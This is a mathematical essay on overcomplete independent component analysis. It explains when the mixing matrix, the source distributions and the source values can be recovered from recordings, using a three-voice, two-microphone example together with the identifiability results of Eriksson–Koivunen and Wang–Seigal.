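# Identifying the mixing matrix versus recovering the sources in overcomplete independent component analysis

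## What is being estimated: the mixing matrix, the source distributions or the source values?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that explains several simultaneous measurements as weighted sums of hidden sources that vary independently of one another. The usual example is a room in which several people talk while several microphones record. Each microphone picks up every voice, at a strength that depends on where the speaker sits, and the analyst has only the recordings. Engineers call the task of working back from the recordings blind source separation, because they know little or nothing beforehand about the voices or how the room mixes them. Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, uses an example with three speakers and three microphones. With three speakers and only two microphones,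 the task splits into separate questions with different answers.

Write x for the p measurements at one moment and s for the values of the m sources at that moment. The ICA model is

x = A s,

where A, the mixing matrix, has p rows and m columns of constant numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of source j in measurement i, so column j as a whole is the direction in which source j appears in the observations. The analyst observes x many times over, with the same A each time and a new s each time. When m is larger than p, the model is overcomplete.

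The online demonstration *Blind Audio Source Separation* has this shape. It mixes three speech signals into two channels, with weights 0.4000, 0.8315 and 0.5657 in one channel and −0.6928, −0.3444 and 0.5657 in the other, and then adds some noise. In a real room, echoes arrive late, so each recording also contains earlier moments of every voice. Olsson and Hansen, in *Blind separation of more sources than sensors in convolutive mixtures*, use a model with such delays for recordings of three speakers by two microphones. The equation x = A s leaves out the delays and the noise.

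A matrix with simpler numbers is enough to show what goes wrong and what does not. Let A have the columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so that

x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃.

Voice 1 reaches only the first microphone, voice 2 only the second, and voice 3 reaches both equally. An analyst might want the mixing matrix A, the distribution of each source (for example, how often voice 3 is loud), or the values of s₁, s₂ and s₃ at a particular moment. Someone who wants to listen to one speaker needs the values. An analyst doing causal inference may need only A. Wang and Seigal (2026) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that in causal inference the mixing matrix describes how the variables affect one another, while the sources are only the outside noise.

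All of this assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that the values of some carry no information about the values of the others. Formally, the joint distribution function of the sources is the product of their separate distribution functions. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, except for jointly Gaussian variables, which are independent whenever they are uncorrelated. A Gaussian variable has a bell-shaped distribution specified completely by its mean and variance, and this exception causes problems. Independence is also a strong assumption for real data. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) reports growing interest in weaker assumptions, in econometrics among other fields, though the model stops being identifiable if the assumptions are too weak.

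### Order and scale

No amount of data can settle the order of the columns of A, or their scale. Take source 3 in the running example, halve its value at every moment, and double its column from (1,1) to (2,2). The recordings stay exactly as they were, and the halved source is as independent of the other two as the original. Multiplying both the source and its column by −1 makes no difference either, and nor does relabelling the voices, provided the columns move along with them. In symbols, let Λ be a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales, and P a permutation matrix, which reorders. Then

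x = A s = (A Λ P)(P⁻¹ Λ⁻¹ s),

and the entries of P⁻¹ Λ⁻¹ s are independent whenever the entries of s are. Eriksson's name for this is the fundamental indeterminacy.

Analysts usually remove part of this ambiguity by convention. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give every source a mean of zero and a variance of one, which still leaves the signs and the order open. The loss is small, because a voice at the wrong volume is still the same voice. For the matrix in our running example, the data can at best reveal three lines through the origin: the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and the diagonal.

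Even that would be impossible if two columns were collinear, meaning that they lay on the same line. Suppose column 3 were (2,0) instead of (1,1). Source 1 and source 3 would then reach only the first microphone, always as the sum s₁ + 2s₃, so they could be treated as a single source. Conversely, a Gaussian source can be split into two independent Gaussian sources, and each of those can be split again, so if collinear columns were allowed, even the number of sources would be arbitrary. Eriksson therefore allows only what he calls reduced representations, pairs (A, s) in which no two columns of A are collinear.

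### Separable, identifiable, unique

In 2004 Eriksson and his supervisor, Visa Koivunen, published conditions for three kinds of success with this model. The thesis defines each kind by how far another matrix B and another vector r of independent sources can differ from A and s while still giving the same x.

Only proper representations count, meaning reduced ones that satisfy every assumption the analyst has made about the model. For example, Eriksson constructs a mixture of two non-Gaussian sources, each containing some Gaussian noise, and shows that the same mixture fits a model with four sources, two of them Gaussian. The mixing-matrix columns for the two Gaussian sources can point in any pair of perpendicular directions, so there are infinitely many such models. An analyst who has assumed non-Gaussian sources can discard all the four-source models and is left with the original.

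The model is separable if some matrix W returns the sources up to order and scale,

W x = Λ P s,

and if every W for which W x has m independent entries does this. The requirement on every such W is what helps someone who works blind, since it means that a search for independent outputs cannot end at the wrong ones.

Eriksson and Koivunen call the model identifiable if, for any two proper representations (A, s) and (B, r) of x, every column of A is collinear with a column of B and vice versa. The distribution of x then determines the columns of A up to order and scale. Wang and Seigal instead call the matrix itself identifiable if it can be recovered for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian among them. A matrix can fail this test and still belong to a model that is identifiable in Eriksson and Koivunen's sense.

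The model is unique if it is identifiable and the sources in any two proper representations have the same distributions up to order, location and scale. The running example shows why location is included. Adding 5 to s₁ and s₂ at every moment and subtracting 5 from s₃ leaves both s₁ + s₃ and s₂ + s₃ unchanged, so we cannot determine the average level of any voice from the recordings. Eriksson notes that this ambiguity disappears in a separable model.

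A separate property is recoverability: the source values are recoverable from a given x if someone who knows A can compute s from that x. Separability is the closest property to this, because a single W then recovers the sources from every observation, but it also requires that the analyst can find W without knowing A. Identifiability neither implies recoverability nor follows from it.

Suppose two microphones record two independent Gaussian voices, s₁ and s₂, each with mean zero and variance one. Let the mixing matrix A be the 2 by 2 identity, so that each microphone records one voice. Then r₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and r₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. A mixing matrix whose columns point along (1,1) and (1,−1) therefore fits the recordings x equally well. Because x has the same distribution under both matrices, the model is not identifiable, even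 though the source values can be recovered if A is known. In the running example with three non-Gaussian sources, the model is identifiable but the source values cannot be recovered.

Uniqueness does not make the source values recoverable. An analyst who knows the distributions of all three sources knows how often and how loudly each person speaks, but not who is speaking now. The analyst can still estimate the source values by taking the source distributions as a prior, the probability distribution assumed for s before seeing x, and computing the posterior, the distribution of s once x is known. Eriksson writes that uniqueness "essentially means separability for overcomplete mixtures", since one could then choose the s with the highest posterior probability. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because the most probable s may be wrong, whereas W x in a separable model is the true s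 up to order and scale.

### Many observations and one observation

The mixing matrix and the source distributions are properties of the whole distribution of x, and the analyst learns about them from many samples, whereas each sample has its own source values. Wang and Seigal's theory assumes access to the full distribution of x, and they deal with finite data separately.

Suppose each voice in the running example is silent nine-tenths of the time, independently of the others. Out of 1,000 observations, about 729 contain no voice, 243 contain one, 27 contain two and perhaps one contains all three. In a plot of x₁ against x₂, the observations with a single voice fall on three lines through the origin, about 81 on each, in the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). These directions give the columns of A up to order and scale, and another thousand observations would make the lines clearer.

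But the dot at x = (1,1) on that plot has two possible explanations. It lies on the diagonal, so it could have come from voice 3 speaking alone, with s = (0,0,1), but it could also have come from voices 1 and 2 speaking together, with s = (1,1,0). More observations don't change the equation for this dot. We might well prefer (0,0,1) because the voices are mostly silent, but that preference comes from a prior on the sources, not from x = A s.

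More data may also fail to determine the parameters. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the probabilistic model, not of the estimation method. In their example of a simulated coin, a computer draws a hidden Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. With enough flips, an observer can estimate this ratio to any accuracy, but no estimator can recover μ from the flips, however many there are.

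### Why the square case hides the difference

With as many microphones as voices the distinction has no practical effect. Remove voice 2 from the running example. The remaining columns (1,0) and (1,1) form an invertible matrix, with x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₃, and its inverse gives

s₃ = x₂ and s₁ = x₁ − x₂.

The observation (1,1) now has a single explanation, s₁ = 0 and s₃ = 1. The same two formulas give the source values for every other observation, and together these values give the source distributions. If the analyst has the columns of A in the wrong order or at the wrong scale, the sources come out in that order and at the corresponding scale, which is the harmless ambiguity from before. Finding A is therefore enough to recover both the source values and their distributions. The same holds with more microphones than voices, provided that A has full column rank, so that some matrix W satisfies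 W A = I.

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gives the classic result for this case. When A is square and invertible, the distribution of x fixes its columns up to order and scale if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The example of two Gaussian voices above shows why the columns are not fixed when a second source is Gaussian. The proof that they are fixed when at most one source is Gaussian relies on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s: if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. A wrong W mixes some non-Gaussian source into two of its outputs, so by this theorem those outputs cannot be independent.

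Comon defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation W of x that makes the components of Wx as independent as possible. Finding W also gives the source values, as Wx, so this definition doesn't distinguish between finding the mixing and finding the sources. Later work has required more precise statements of what is recovered. In their preprint, Wang and Seigal (2024) wrote that "the sources" can be recovered from A when A has a left inverse (a W with WA = I). In the published version, they wrote instead that the *distribution* of the sources can be recovered from A and the distribution of x. Both statements are true when A has a left inverse, but an overcomplete A has none.

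Even in the square case, knowing A does not give s if the measurements contain noise. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one cannot remove the noise completely, so one can obtain at most the posterior p(s | x, A). In the overcomplete model, knowing A perfectly does not by itself determine s, even when the measurements are noiseless.

Put voice 2 back and return to the observation x = (1,1). There are two equations, s₁ + s₃ = 1 and s₂ + s₃ = 1, for three unknowns. Write t for the value of s₃. Both s₁ and s₂ must then equal 1 − t, and there is no further condition on t. The solution set, which contains every source vector s with A s = x, is

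{ (1 − t, 1 − t, t) : t any real number }.

Setting t = 1 gives voice 3 alone, and t = 0 gives voices 1 and 2 together. All three voices have the same value at t = ½, which gives (½, ½, ½), while t = −2 gives (3, 3, −2). Any two of these solutions differ by a multiple of (−1, −1, 1), which A maps to zero.

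## When is the mixing matrix unique with more sources than observations?

That calculation took A as known. An analyst who has only the recordings must first get A from the distribution of x, and when A is overcomplete there is no separating matrix W to search for. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004), in *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, proved that the distribution of x can determine A anyway. Their theorem, as Eriksson restates it in his thesis, applies to mixing matrices in which no two columns are collinear. The model x = A s is identifiable if

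- all the sources are non-Gaussian, or
- A has full column rank and at most one source is Gaussian.

The full-rank condition covers Comon's square case and the case of more microphones than sources. It never holds for an overcomplete A, because p-dimensional space cannot have more than p linearly independent columns. With more sources than observations, uniqueness therefore depends entirely on the sources being non-Gaussian. The theorem puts no upper limit on m, so in principle two microphones are enough to find the columns for three voices or three hundred, which Eriksson calls "rather striking".

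### Why non-Gaussian sources fix the columns

In *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, Eriksson and Koivunen write out the argument for complex-valued signals, loosely following a proof for the real-valued case in a 1973 monograph by Kagan, Linnik and Rao. The real-valued case is easier to follow on the running example.

The main tool is the characteristic function of a random variable s, φ(t) = E[exp(i t s)], where E is the expected value and i is the square root of −1. Every distribution has one, even a distribution with no finite variance, and no two distributions share one. For the pair (x₁, x₂) the function has two arguments, and the exponent contains

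u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + (u₁ + u₂)s₃.

Because the sources are independent, the expected value of the product of exponentials is the product of their expected values. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

Ψ(u₁, u₂) = Ψ₁(u₁) + Ψ₂(u₂) + Ψ₃(u₁ + u₂).

Here Ψ is the log characteristic function of x, and Ψ₁, Ψ₂ and Ψ₃ are those of the sources. The equation holds near u = 0, where none of the characteristic functions is zero. For a general A, Ψ(u) is a sum of one-variable functions Ψ_j(a_j·u), one for each source j, where a_j is column j of A.

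Sometimes the directions of A's columns can be read directly from the graph of Ψ. A Cauchy variable, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, has the log characteristic function −|t|. If all three voices were Cauchy, Ψ would be −|u₁| − |u₂| − |u₁ + u₂|. Its graph has creases along the lines u₁ = 0, u₂ = 0 and u₁ + u₂ = 0, and each crease is perpendicular to a column of A.

Most sources leave no crease, and for them the proof compares two rival explanations. Suppose someone claims that the columns are really (1,0), (0,1) and (1,2), with independent sources r₁, r₂ and r₃ whose log characteristic functions are R₁, R₂ and R₃. If both models give the same distribution of x, then

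Ψ₃(u₁ + u₂) − R₃(u₁ + 2u₂) = f(u₁) + g(u₂),

where f = R₁ − Ψ₁ and g = R₂ − Ψ₂. Now increase u₁ by 2h and decrease u₂ by h. The sum u₁ + 2u₂ stays the same while u₁ + u₂ grows by h, so subtracting the original equation removes R₃:

Ψ₃(u₁ + u₂ + h) − Ψ₃(u₁ + u₂) = [f(u₁ + 2h) − f(u₁)] + [g(u₂ − h) − g(u₂)].

If we increase u₁ by another small amount k and subtract again, the terms in g cancel, leaving a function of u₁ + u₂ on the left and a function of u₁ alone on the right. We can vary u₂ with u₁ fixed without changing the right-hand side, so the left-hand side must be constant. Taking differences of Ψ₃ twice therefore gives a constant for any small h and k. A continuous function with this property is a polynomial of degree at most two.

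With more columns, the same method removes one unwanted direction per shift, and each shift raises the bound on the polynomial's degree by one. With more than two microphones, Eriksson and Koivunen first project x onto two dimensions, choosing the projection so that the column in question does not become collinear with any other. In every case, if a column of A is missing from the rival matrix, the log characteristic function of its source equals a polynomial in a neighborhood of zero.

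By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, the only random variables with this property are Gaussian, counting a constant as a Gaussian with zero variance. The logarithm of a Gaussian's characteristic function is a polynomial of degree at most two, and the exponential of a higher-degree polynomial is not the characteristic function of any random variable. For example, if exp(−t⁴) were a characteristic function, the variable would have zero variance, because the second derivative at zero is zero. The variable would then be a constant, but the characteristic function of a constant has absolute value 1 everywhere, while exp(−t⁴) is less than 1 for every nonzero t.

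So the rival model can omit the column (1,1) only if voice 3 is Gaussian. If it isn't, (1,1) appears in every model that fits, and the same holds for the other two columns. Swapping the roles of the two models shows that the rival has no additional columns, provided its sources are non-Gaussian. The restriction to proper representations matters in this step, which also explains why the theorem fixes the number of sources as well as their directions.

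### What goes wrong with collinear columns or two Gaussian sources

With column 3 at (2,0), as in the previous section's example of collinear columns, Ψ contains Ψ₁(u₁) + Ψ₃(2u₁), a single function of u₁ that no shift can separate into its two terms. Eriksson adds that Poisson, gamma and Cauchy sources can be split into independent parts, as Gaussian ones can, so excluding Gaussian sources would not be enough to make a model that allows collinear columns identifiable. Wang and Seigal conclude that when no source is Gaussian, the model is identifiable exactly when no two columns are collinear.

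Two Gaussian sources can still be rotated as in the previous section, even when non-Gaussian voices are added. If voices 1 and 2 in the running example are Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, they contribute −½(u₁² + u₂²) to Ψ. Two such sources with any other perpendicular pair of unit-length columns would contribute the same term.

The proof's argument still applies to each non-Gaussian source separately, so voice 3's column, (1,1), appears in every model that fits.

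### Exactly one Gaussian source

In an overcomplete model, the other columns may not determine the column of a single Gaussian source, even though there is no second Gaussian source to rotate it with. Eriksson says that for such models "even single normal r.v. is too much", where "normal r.v." means a Gaussian random variable. Eriksson and Koivunen show this with a mixture whose matrix has the columns of the running example in a different order. Wang and Seigal give a similar counterexample with the columns in the usual order.

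Let e₁ and e₂ be exponential variables with rate 1 and let g₁ and g₂ be standard Gaussians, all independent. Take the running matrix with the sources

s₁ = e₁, s₂ = e₂ − g₁ + g₂, s₃ = g₁ + g₂.

These are independent, because the sum and the difference of two standard Gaussians are independent, and only s₃ is Gaussian. The recordings are

x₁ = e₁ + g₁ + g₂ and x₂ = e₂ + 2g₂.

Now replace the column (1,1) with (1,2) and take the sources

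r₁ = e₁ + g₁, r₂ = e₂, r₃ = g₂.

These are also independent, and again only the last is Gaussian. The recordings are r₁ + r₃ = e₁ + g₁ + g₂ and r₂ + 2r₃ = e₂ + 2g₂, the same as before. The two models produce identical observations, so no amount of data could determine whether the third column is (1,1) or (1,2).

This is possible because the non-Gaussian sources contain Gaussian noise. Moving some of that noise from s₂ to r₁ compensates for changing the direction of the third column. Wang and Seigal worked out exactly when such an exchange is possible.

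Suppose the last source is Gaussian with variance one and has column a_m, and suppose a rival model gives it the column b instead. The non-Gaussian columns are the same in both models. Equating the two log characteristic functions shows that those of matching non-Gaussian sources differ by polynomials, and the quadratic terms then have to satisfy

b bᵀ = a_m a_mᵀ + λ₁ a₁a₁ᵀ + … + λ_{m−1} a_{m−1}a_{m−1}ᵀ

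for some real numbers λ₁, …, λ_{m−1}. Each product such as b bᵀ is a p by p symmetric matrix of rank one, whose entry in row i and column j is b_i b_j. Conversely, whenever such an equation holds, we can build two models that fit the same x. Start from any non-Gaussian variables, the same in both models. Where λ_j is positive, add independent Gaussian noise of variance λ_j to source j of the original model, and where it is negative, add noise of variance |λ_j| to source j of the rival.

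By Wang and Seigal's criterion, a matrix A with no two collinear columns is identifiable for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian if and only if the linear span of a₁a₁ᵀ, …, a_m a_mᵀ contains a real matrix b bᵀ only when b is collinear to a column of A. The condition involves only second powers of the columns because a Gaussian has no higher-order terms, though Wang and Seigal remark that this may seem surprising.

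The running matrix fails the test as badly as possible. A symmetric 2 by 2 matrix has three free entries, and the three matrices a_j a_jᵀ are linearly independent, so their span contains every symmetric matrix and every b passes. For b = (1,2) the combination is

b bᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ.

No choice of three columns would do better with only two microphones.

With more microphones a single Gaussian source can be harmless. One of Wang and Seigal's examples has p = 4 and m = 6, with the four coordinate directions as columns together with (1,1,1,0) and (0,1,1,1). They check it by computer algebra, but a short calculation by hand is enough. Only the last two columns contribute to the off-diagonal entries of the span. Call their coefficients α and β. Then b must satisfy

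b₁b₂ = b₁b₃ = α, b₂b₄ = b₃b₄ = β, b₂b₃ = α + β and b₁b₄ = 0.

The last equation makes b₁ or b₄ zero. If b₄ = 0, then β = 0 and the products b₁b₂, b₁b₃ and b₂b₃ all equal α. If α is not zero, then b₁ = b₂ = b₃, so b is collinear with (1,1,1,0). If α is zero, at most one entry of b can be non-zero, so b lies along a coordinate direction. The case b₁ = 0 follows by symmetry. The span therefore gives no new directions for b, and this matrix is identifiable even with a Gaussian source. Eriksson's conclusion is thus right for two microphones but too pessimistic in general.

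### How many sources a typical matrix can have

Checking the criterion means solving a system of quadratic equations, and Wang and Seigal know of no polynomial-time algorithm for this. They therefore also give a rule for generic matrices, meaning all matrices except a set of probability zero. The rule's threshold is close to p(p−1)/2.

| Observations p | Generic A identifiable | Either outcome has positive probability | Generic A not identifiable |
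|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | m ≤ 2 | none | m ≥ 3 |
| 3 | m ≤ 4 | none | m ≥ 5 |
| 4 | m ≤ 6 | none | m ≥ 7 |
| 5 | m ≤ 10 | none | m ≥ 11 |
| 6 | m ≤ 15 | m = 16 | m ≥ 17 |
| 10 | m ≤ 45 | m = 46 | m ≥ 47 |

Counting equations and unknowns mostly explains when the mixing matrix is unique. A symmetric p by p matrix has p(p+1)/2 free entries, and m generic rank-one matrices span a space of dimension m, so p(p+1)/2 − m linear equations describe the span. Substituting b bᵀ for the matrix turns each of them into a quadratic equation in b, which has p − 1 unknowns up to scale. When m is at most p(p−1)/2, there are more equations than unknowns, and we should expect no solutions besides the columns of the mixing matrix. If there are fewer equations than unknowns, there are infinitely many solutions.

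When there are as many equations as unknowns, uniqueness depends on p. A generic system of p − 1 quadratic equations in p − 1 unknowns has 2^(p−1) complex solutions. For p = 3 and m = 4, there are four solutions, which correspond to the four columns of the mixing matrix. For p = 4 and m = 7, there are eight solutions, seven of which correspond to columns. Non-real solutions of real equations come in conjugate pairs, so the eighth must be real, and it gives a rival column. For p = 6 and m = 16, 16 of the 32 solutions don't correspond to columns, and they may or may not all be non-real.

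A generic rule can fail for real mixing matrices, because they may have structure. In the preprint version, Wang and Seigal note that a matrix is non-identifiable if three of its columns lie in one plane through the origin, however many microphones there are, because within that plane the columns behave like the running matrix. A matrix can also be arbitrarily close to this arrangement and still be identifiable. For example, the matrix A with columns (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,t) is invertible, and so identifiable, for every non-zero t, but at t = 0 it is the running matrix with a silent third microphone. I expect estimates to be poor when t is small but non-zero, even though A still meets the criterion.

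The criterion is also strict in requiring uniqueness for every choice of sources. Suppose voice 3 is Gaussian and always on, while voices 1 and 2 are each silent nine-tenths of the time, independently. In 81% of observations voice 3 is alone, and x lies exactly on the diagonal. A rival model with the column (1,2) could produce such a point only when r₃ = r₁ − r₂, which has probability zero for a Gaussian r₃ independent of r₁ and r₂. The third column is therefore fixed, even though the running matrix fails the criterion. The exponential example relied on Gaussian components in the other sources, which a voice that is often exactly silent cannot have. Eriksson and Koivunen saw that a single Gaussian source could be allowed by restricting the Gaussian components of the others, but they considered such a condition "unnecessarily complicated" and did not state it formally.

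### Fourth-order cumulants are not enough

The identifiability proof compares log characteristic functions at every u near zero. Many practical methods use only a few cumulants, which are coefficients in the Taylor expansion of Ψ. The second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The third-order ones measure asymmetry, and the fourth-order ones measure how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. For a Gaussian, all cumulants of third order and above are zero.

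Two recordings have five distinct fourth-order cumulants, depending on whether x₂ appears zero, one, two, three or four times. Let the three sources in the running example be symmetric, with variance one and the same non-zero fourth cumulant k. The five numbers are then 2k, k, k, k and 2k. They are equivalent to the polynomial

k[u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + (u₁ + u₂)⁴],

which is the fourth-order part of Ψ apart from a constant factor. Expanding both sides confirms that

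u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + (u₁ + u₂)⁴ = (1/9)[(u₁ − u₂)⁴ + (u₁ + 2u₂)⁴ + (2u₁ + u₂)⁴].

So a matrix with columns (1,−1), (1,2) and (2,1), with sources that each have fourth cumulant k/9, gives the same five numbers. None of its columns is collinear with a column of the true matrix.

This is one member of a continuous family. Both sides equal 2(u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂²)², and the expression in brackets stays the same under a one-parameter group of skewed rotations. For any angle θ define

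c(θ) = (cos θ + sin θ/√3, 2 sin θ/√3).

For any θ, the three columns c(θ), c(θ + 120°) and c(θ + 240°), each with fourth cumulant k, reproduce all five numbers. Up to sign, they are the true columns at θ = 0 and the columns (2,1), (1,−1) and (1,2), each divided by √3, at θ = 30°. As θ goes from 0 to 60°, the columns turn continuously until each has taken the place of another, again up to sign.

The family does not depend on the sources having equal cumulants. Three columns have three directions and three fourth cumulants, six unknowns in all, and there are five equations. More precisely, we can describe any three candidate directions as the zeros of a homogeneous cubic polynomial q in two coordinates. If the true sources have fourth cumulants k₁, k₂ and k₃, then matching the five numbers requires

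k₁q(1,0) + k₃q(1,1) = 0 and k₂q(0,1) + k₃q(1,1) = 0.

A cubic of this kind has four coefficients, so two equations leave a two-dimensional space of cubics, or one free parameter once we ignore the scale of q. Cubics near the true one still have three distinct real zeros, and each of these cubics gives a valid set of three columns.

Adding the covariances does not help in the symmetric example, because the second-order part of Ψ is proportional to u₁² + u₂² + (u₁ + u₂)² = 2(u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂²), which is the same for every θ. We can also give the rival sources the same distribution as the true ones. The odd-order cumulants are zero by symmetry, so the two models agree on every cumulant up to the fifth order and first differ at the sixth. If each source has sixth cumulant k₆, then the sixth cumulant of x₁ is 2k₆ with the true columns and (22/9)k₆ with those at θ = 30°.

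The mixing matrix is easier to identify when the sources are skewed, because their third-order cumulants add another linear equation for q, and three equations usually have only the true cubic as a solution. For three exponential sources of equal rate, the third- and fourth-order cumulants together determine the columns. But no fixed list of cumulants is enough to determine the columns for all the sources that the theorem allows, and some of those sources, such as the Cauchy voices, have no cumulants.

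### From the exact distribution to real recordings

The theorem compares exact distributions, but an analyst with finite data can only estimate them. This limitation matters more as the number of sources grows. Eriksson connects the practical limits with the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent variables approaches a Gaussian. If m sources with the same distribution reach a microphone at equal strength, the fourth cumulant of the recording, divided by the square of its variance, is 1/m of that of a single source. The sixth cumulant, divided by the cube of the variance, shrinks by a factor of m². A recording of a hundred voices is therefore much closer to Gaussian than a recording of one, which makes the columns harder to estimate because they are identifiable only through departures from a Gaussian distribution.

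More sources require cumulants of higher order. Two microphones supply d + 1 distinct cumulants of order d, and each source has its own unknown cumulant at each order. With ten sources, every order up to nine has at least as many unknown source cumulants as equations, so these orders place no constraint on small changes in the directions of the columns. The constraints begin at the tenth order, where cumulant estimates are known to be very unstable. A method that works with the characteristic function directly avoids listing cumulants, but the information it needs is just as hard to estimate. I therefore read the result about three hundred voices and two microphones as a statement about what the distribution contains, not a guarantee about recordings. The mostly silent voices of the previous section are an easier case, since their columns show up as lines in a plot and sparsity gives a separate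 way to establish uniqueness.

The theorem also assumes that the sources are exactly independent and the mixing is exactly linear. People in a conversation tend to stop talking when someone else starts, so their voices are not independent, and the log characteristic function of x no longer splits into one-variable functions. A microphone that distorts loud sounds makes the mixing nonlinear, which also prevents this split. The theorem does not bound the error in A for small violations of either assumption.

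The mixing matrix A can still be identified when the microphones add Gaussian noise. In the running example, noise in the first microphone acts like an addition to voice 1, and noise in the second like an addition to voice 2. By a theorem of Cramér, a non-Gaussian variable plus independent Gaussian noise is still non-Gaussian. So if the noise in the two microphones is independent, the noisy recordings still satisfy the uniqueness theorem with the same A. In other models, the noise may add columns to the mixing matrix, but the columns of the non-Gaussian sources are still determined.

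The theorem also doesn't come with an algorithm. Its proof shows that the columns of two complete models must agree, but doesn't construct either model from x. In 2004 Eriksson wrote that all existing identification methods were based on cumulants or characteristic functions. Wang and Seigal have since proposed a method for models with one Gaussian source. It decomposes the fourth-order cumulants into fourth powers of the m − 1 non-Gaussian columns, then searches numerically for one more rank-one matrix in the span of the covariance matrix of x and each of those columns' outer product with itself. They prove that the second- and fourth-order cumulants determine a generic A that meets their criterion, if the non-Gaussian sources have non-zero fourth cumulants and m is at most p(p−1)/2. With two microphones, this bound allows only one source, so the guarantee doesn't cover the running example.

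## Are the source distributions unique as well?

The columns of A describe how each voice reaches the microphones, but not how often or how loudly anyone speaks. An overcomplete A has no inverse that would turn the distribution of x into that of the sources. Showing that the source distributions are also unique therefore requires a separate theorem, which is why Eriksson and Koivunen define uniqueness separately from identifiability. If the model is unique, the analyst can learn the source prior from the recordings and use it to estimate the source values.

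### Three voices and two microphones

For the running matrix, we can work out the source distributions directly. The log characteristic function of x is Ψ(u₁, u₂) = Ψ₁(u₁) + Ψ₂(u₂) + Ψ₃(u₁ + u₂). Subtracting its values at (u₁, 0) and (0, u₂) removes voices 1 and 2:

Ψ(u₁, u₂) − Ψ(u₁, 0) − Ψ(0, u₂) = Ψ₃(u₁ + u₂) − Ψ₃(u₁) − Ψ₃(u₂).

The analyst knows the left-hand side. If two candidates for Ψ₃ both satisfy the equation, their difference d satisfies d(u₁ + u₂) = d(u₁) + d(u₂). Since d is continuous, it must be a multiple of t, and adding such a term to Ψ₃ only shifts voice 3 by a constant. The recordings therefore determine the distribution of voice 3 up to location. Ψ(u, 0) − Ψ₃(u) then gives the distribution of voice 1, also up to location, and the distribution of voice 2 follows in the same way.

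Statisticians knew this result long before ICA existed. Prakasa Rao (2016), in *Characterizations of probability distributions through Q-independence*, credits Kotlarski with the first version, in 1967. Rao (1971), in *Characterization of probability laws by linear functions*, extended it to any two weighted sums of three independent variables, provided no two columns of weights are collinear. Econometricians use it when they have two error-prone measurements of one quantity, as *Kotlarski's Theorem* explains. In the running example, voice 3 would be the measured quantity, and voices 1 and 2 would be the errors.

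These theorems assume that A is known, so they allow Gaussian sources. The sources need to be non-Gaussian only for finding A. If the three voices are Gaussian with variances v₁, v₂ and v₃, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is v₃. Subtracting v₃ from the variances of the recordings, v₁ + v₃ and v₂ + v₃, gives v₁ and v₂.

The calculation fails if the characteristic function of x is zero somewhere, because its logarithm doesn't exist there. Eriksson gives an example with the running matrix. Voices 1 and 2 each have the characteristic function 1 − |t| for |t| ≤ 1 and zero elsewhere, and voice 3 has 1 − |t|/2 for |t| ≤ 2 and zero elsewhere. The characteristic function of x is φ₁(u₁)φ₂(u₂)φ₃(u₁ + u₂). The product of the first two factors is zero unless u₁ and u₂ both lie between −1 and 1, so the values of φ₃ outside the interval from −2 to 2 have no effect. Replacing φ₃ with a function that repeats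 the same triangle with period 4 therefore leaves the distribution of x unchanged.

The original voice 3 has the continuous density sin²(y)/(πy²), so it is silent with probability zero. The replacement is silent half the time and otherwise takes only odd multiples of π/2 as values. This ambiguity cannot arise if all the voices have bounded loudness, because their characteristic functions are then analytic, so the values near zero determine all the others. It also cannot arise if every voice is silent nine-tenths of the time, because the characteristic functions then never fall below 0.8 in absolute value.

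### The uniqueness theorem

For a general A, suppose that two models of x have the same columns, scaled to agree, and let P_j be the difference between the log characteristic functions of source j in the two models. Near u = 0,

P₁(a₁·u) + … + P_m(a_m·u) = 0.

The differencing argument that proved identifiability also shows that every P_j is a polynomial. A linear P_j changes only the location of source j, so uniqueness can fail near zero only if polynomials of degree two or more cancel.

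Eriksson's theorem gives five ways to rule this out. It uses the Khatri–Rao product ⊙, which multiplies matrices column by column: column j of A ⊙ A lists all the products of two entries of a_j. A characteristic function φ₁ has an exponential factor with a polynomial P if φ₁(t) = φ₂(t) exp(P(t)) for some characteristic function φ₂. The model is unique if any of the following holds:

- (i) The model is separable.
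- (ii) The characteristic functions of all sources are analytic (or all are non-vanishing, meaning never zero), and none has an exponential factor with a polynomial of degree at least 2.
- (iii) All sources are non-Gaussian with non-vanishing characteristic functions, and rank[A ⊙ A] = m.
- (iv) All sources have non-vanishing characteristic functions without exponential factors with a polynomial of degree k, 1 < k ≤ q, and rank[(A ⊙)^q A] = m > rank[(A ⊙)^(q−1) A].
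- (v) All sources are non-Gaussian with finite variances and non-vanishing characteristic functions, and rank[(A ⊙)³ A] = m.

Condition (iii) is the easiest to check. Column j of A ⊙ A is the outer product a_j a_jᵀ written as one long column, so the rank condition means that the m outer products are linearly independent. If the quadratic term of each P_j is c_j t², these terms cancel only if c₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + c_m a_m a_mᵀ = 0, and independence then makes every c_j zero. Higher powers cannot cancel either, because repeatedly differentiating a relation between them gives relations between squares.

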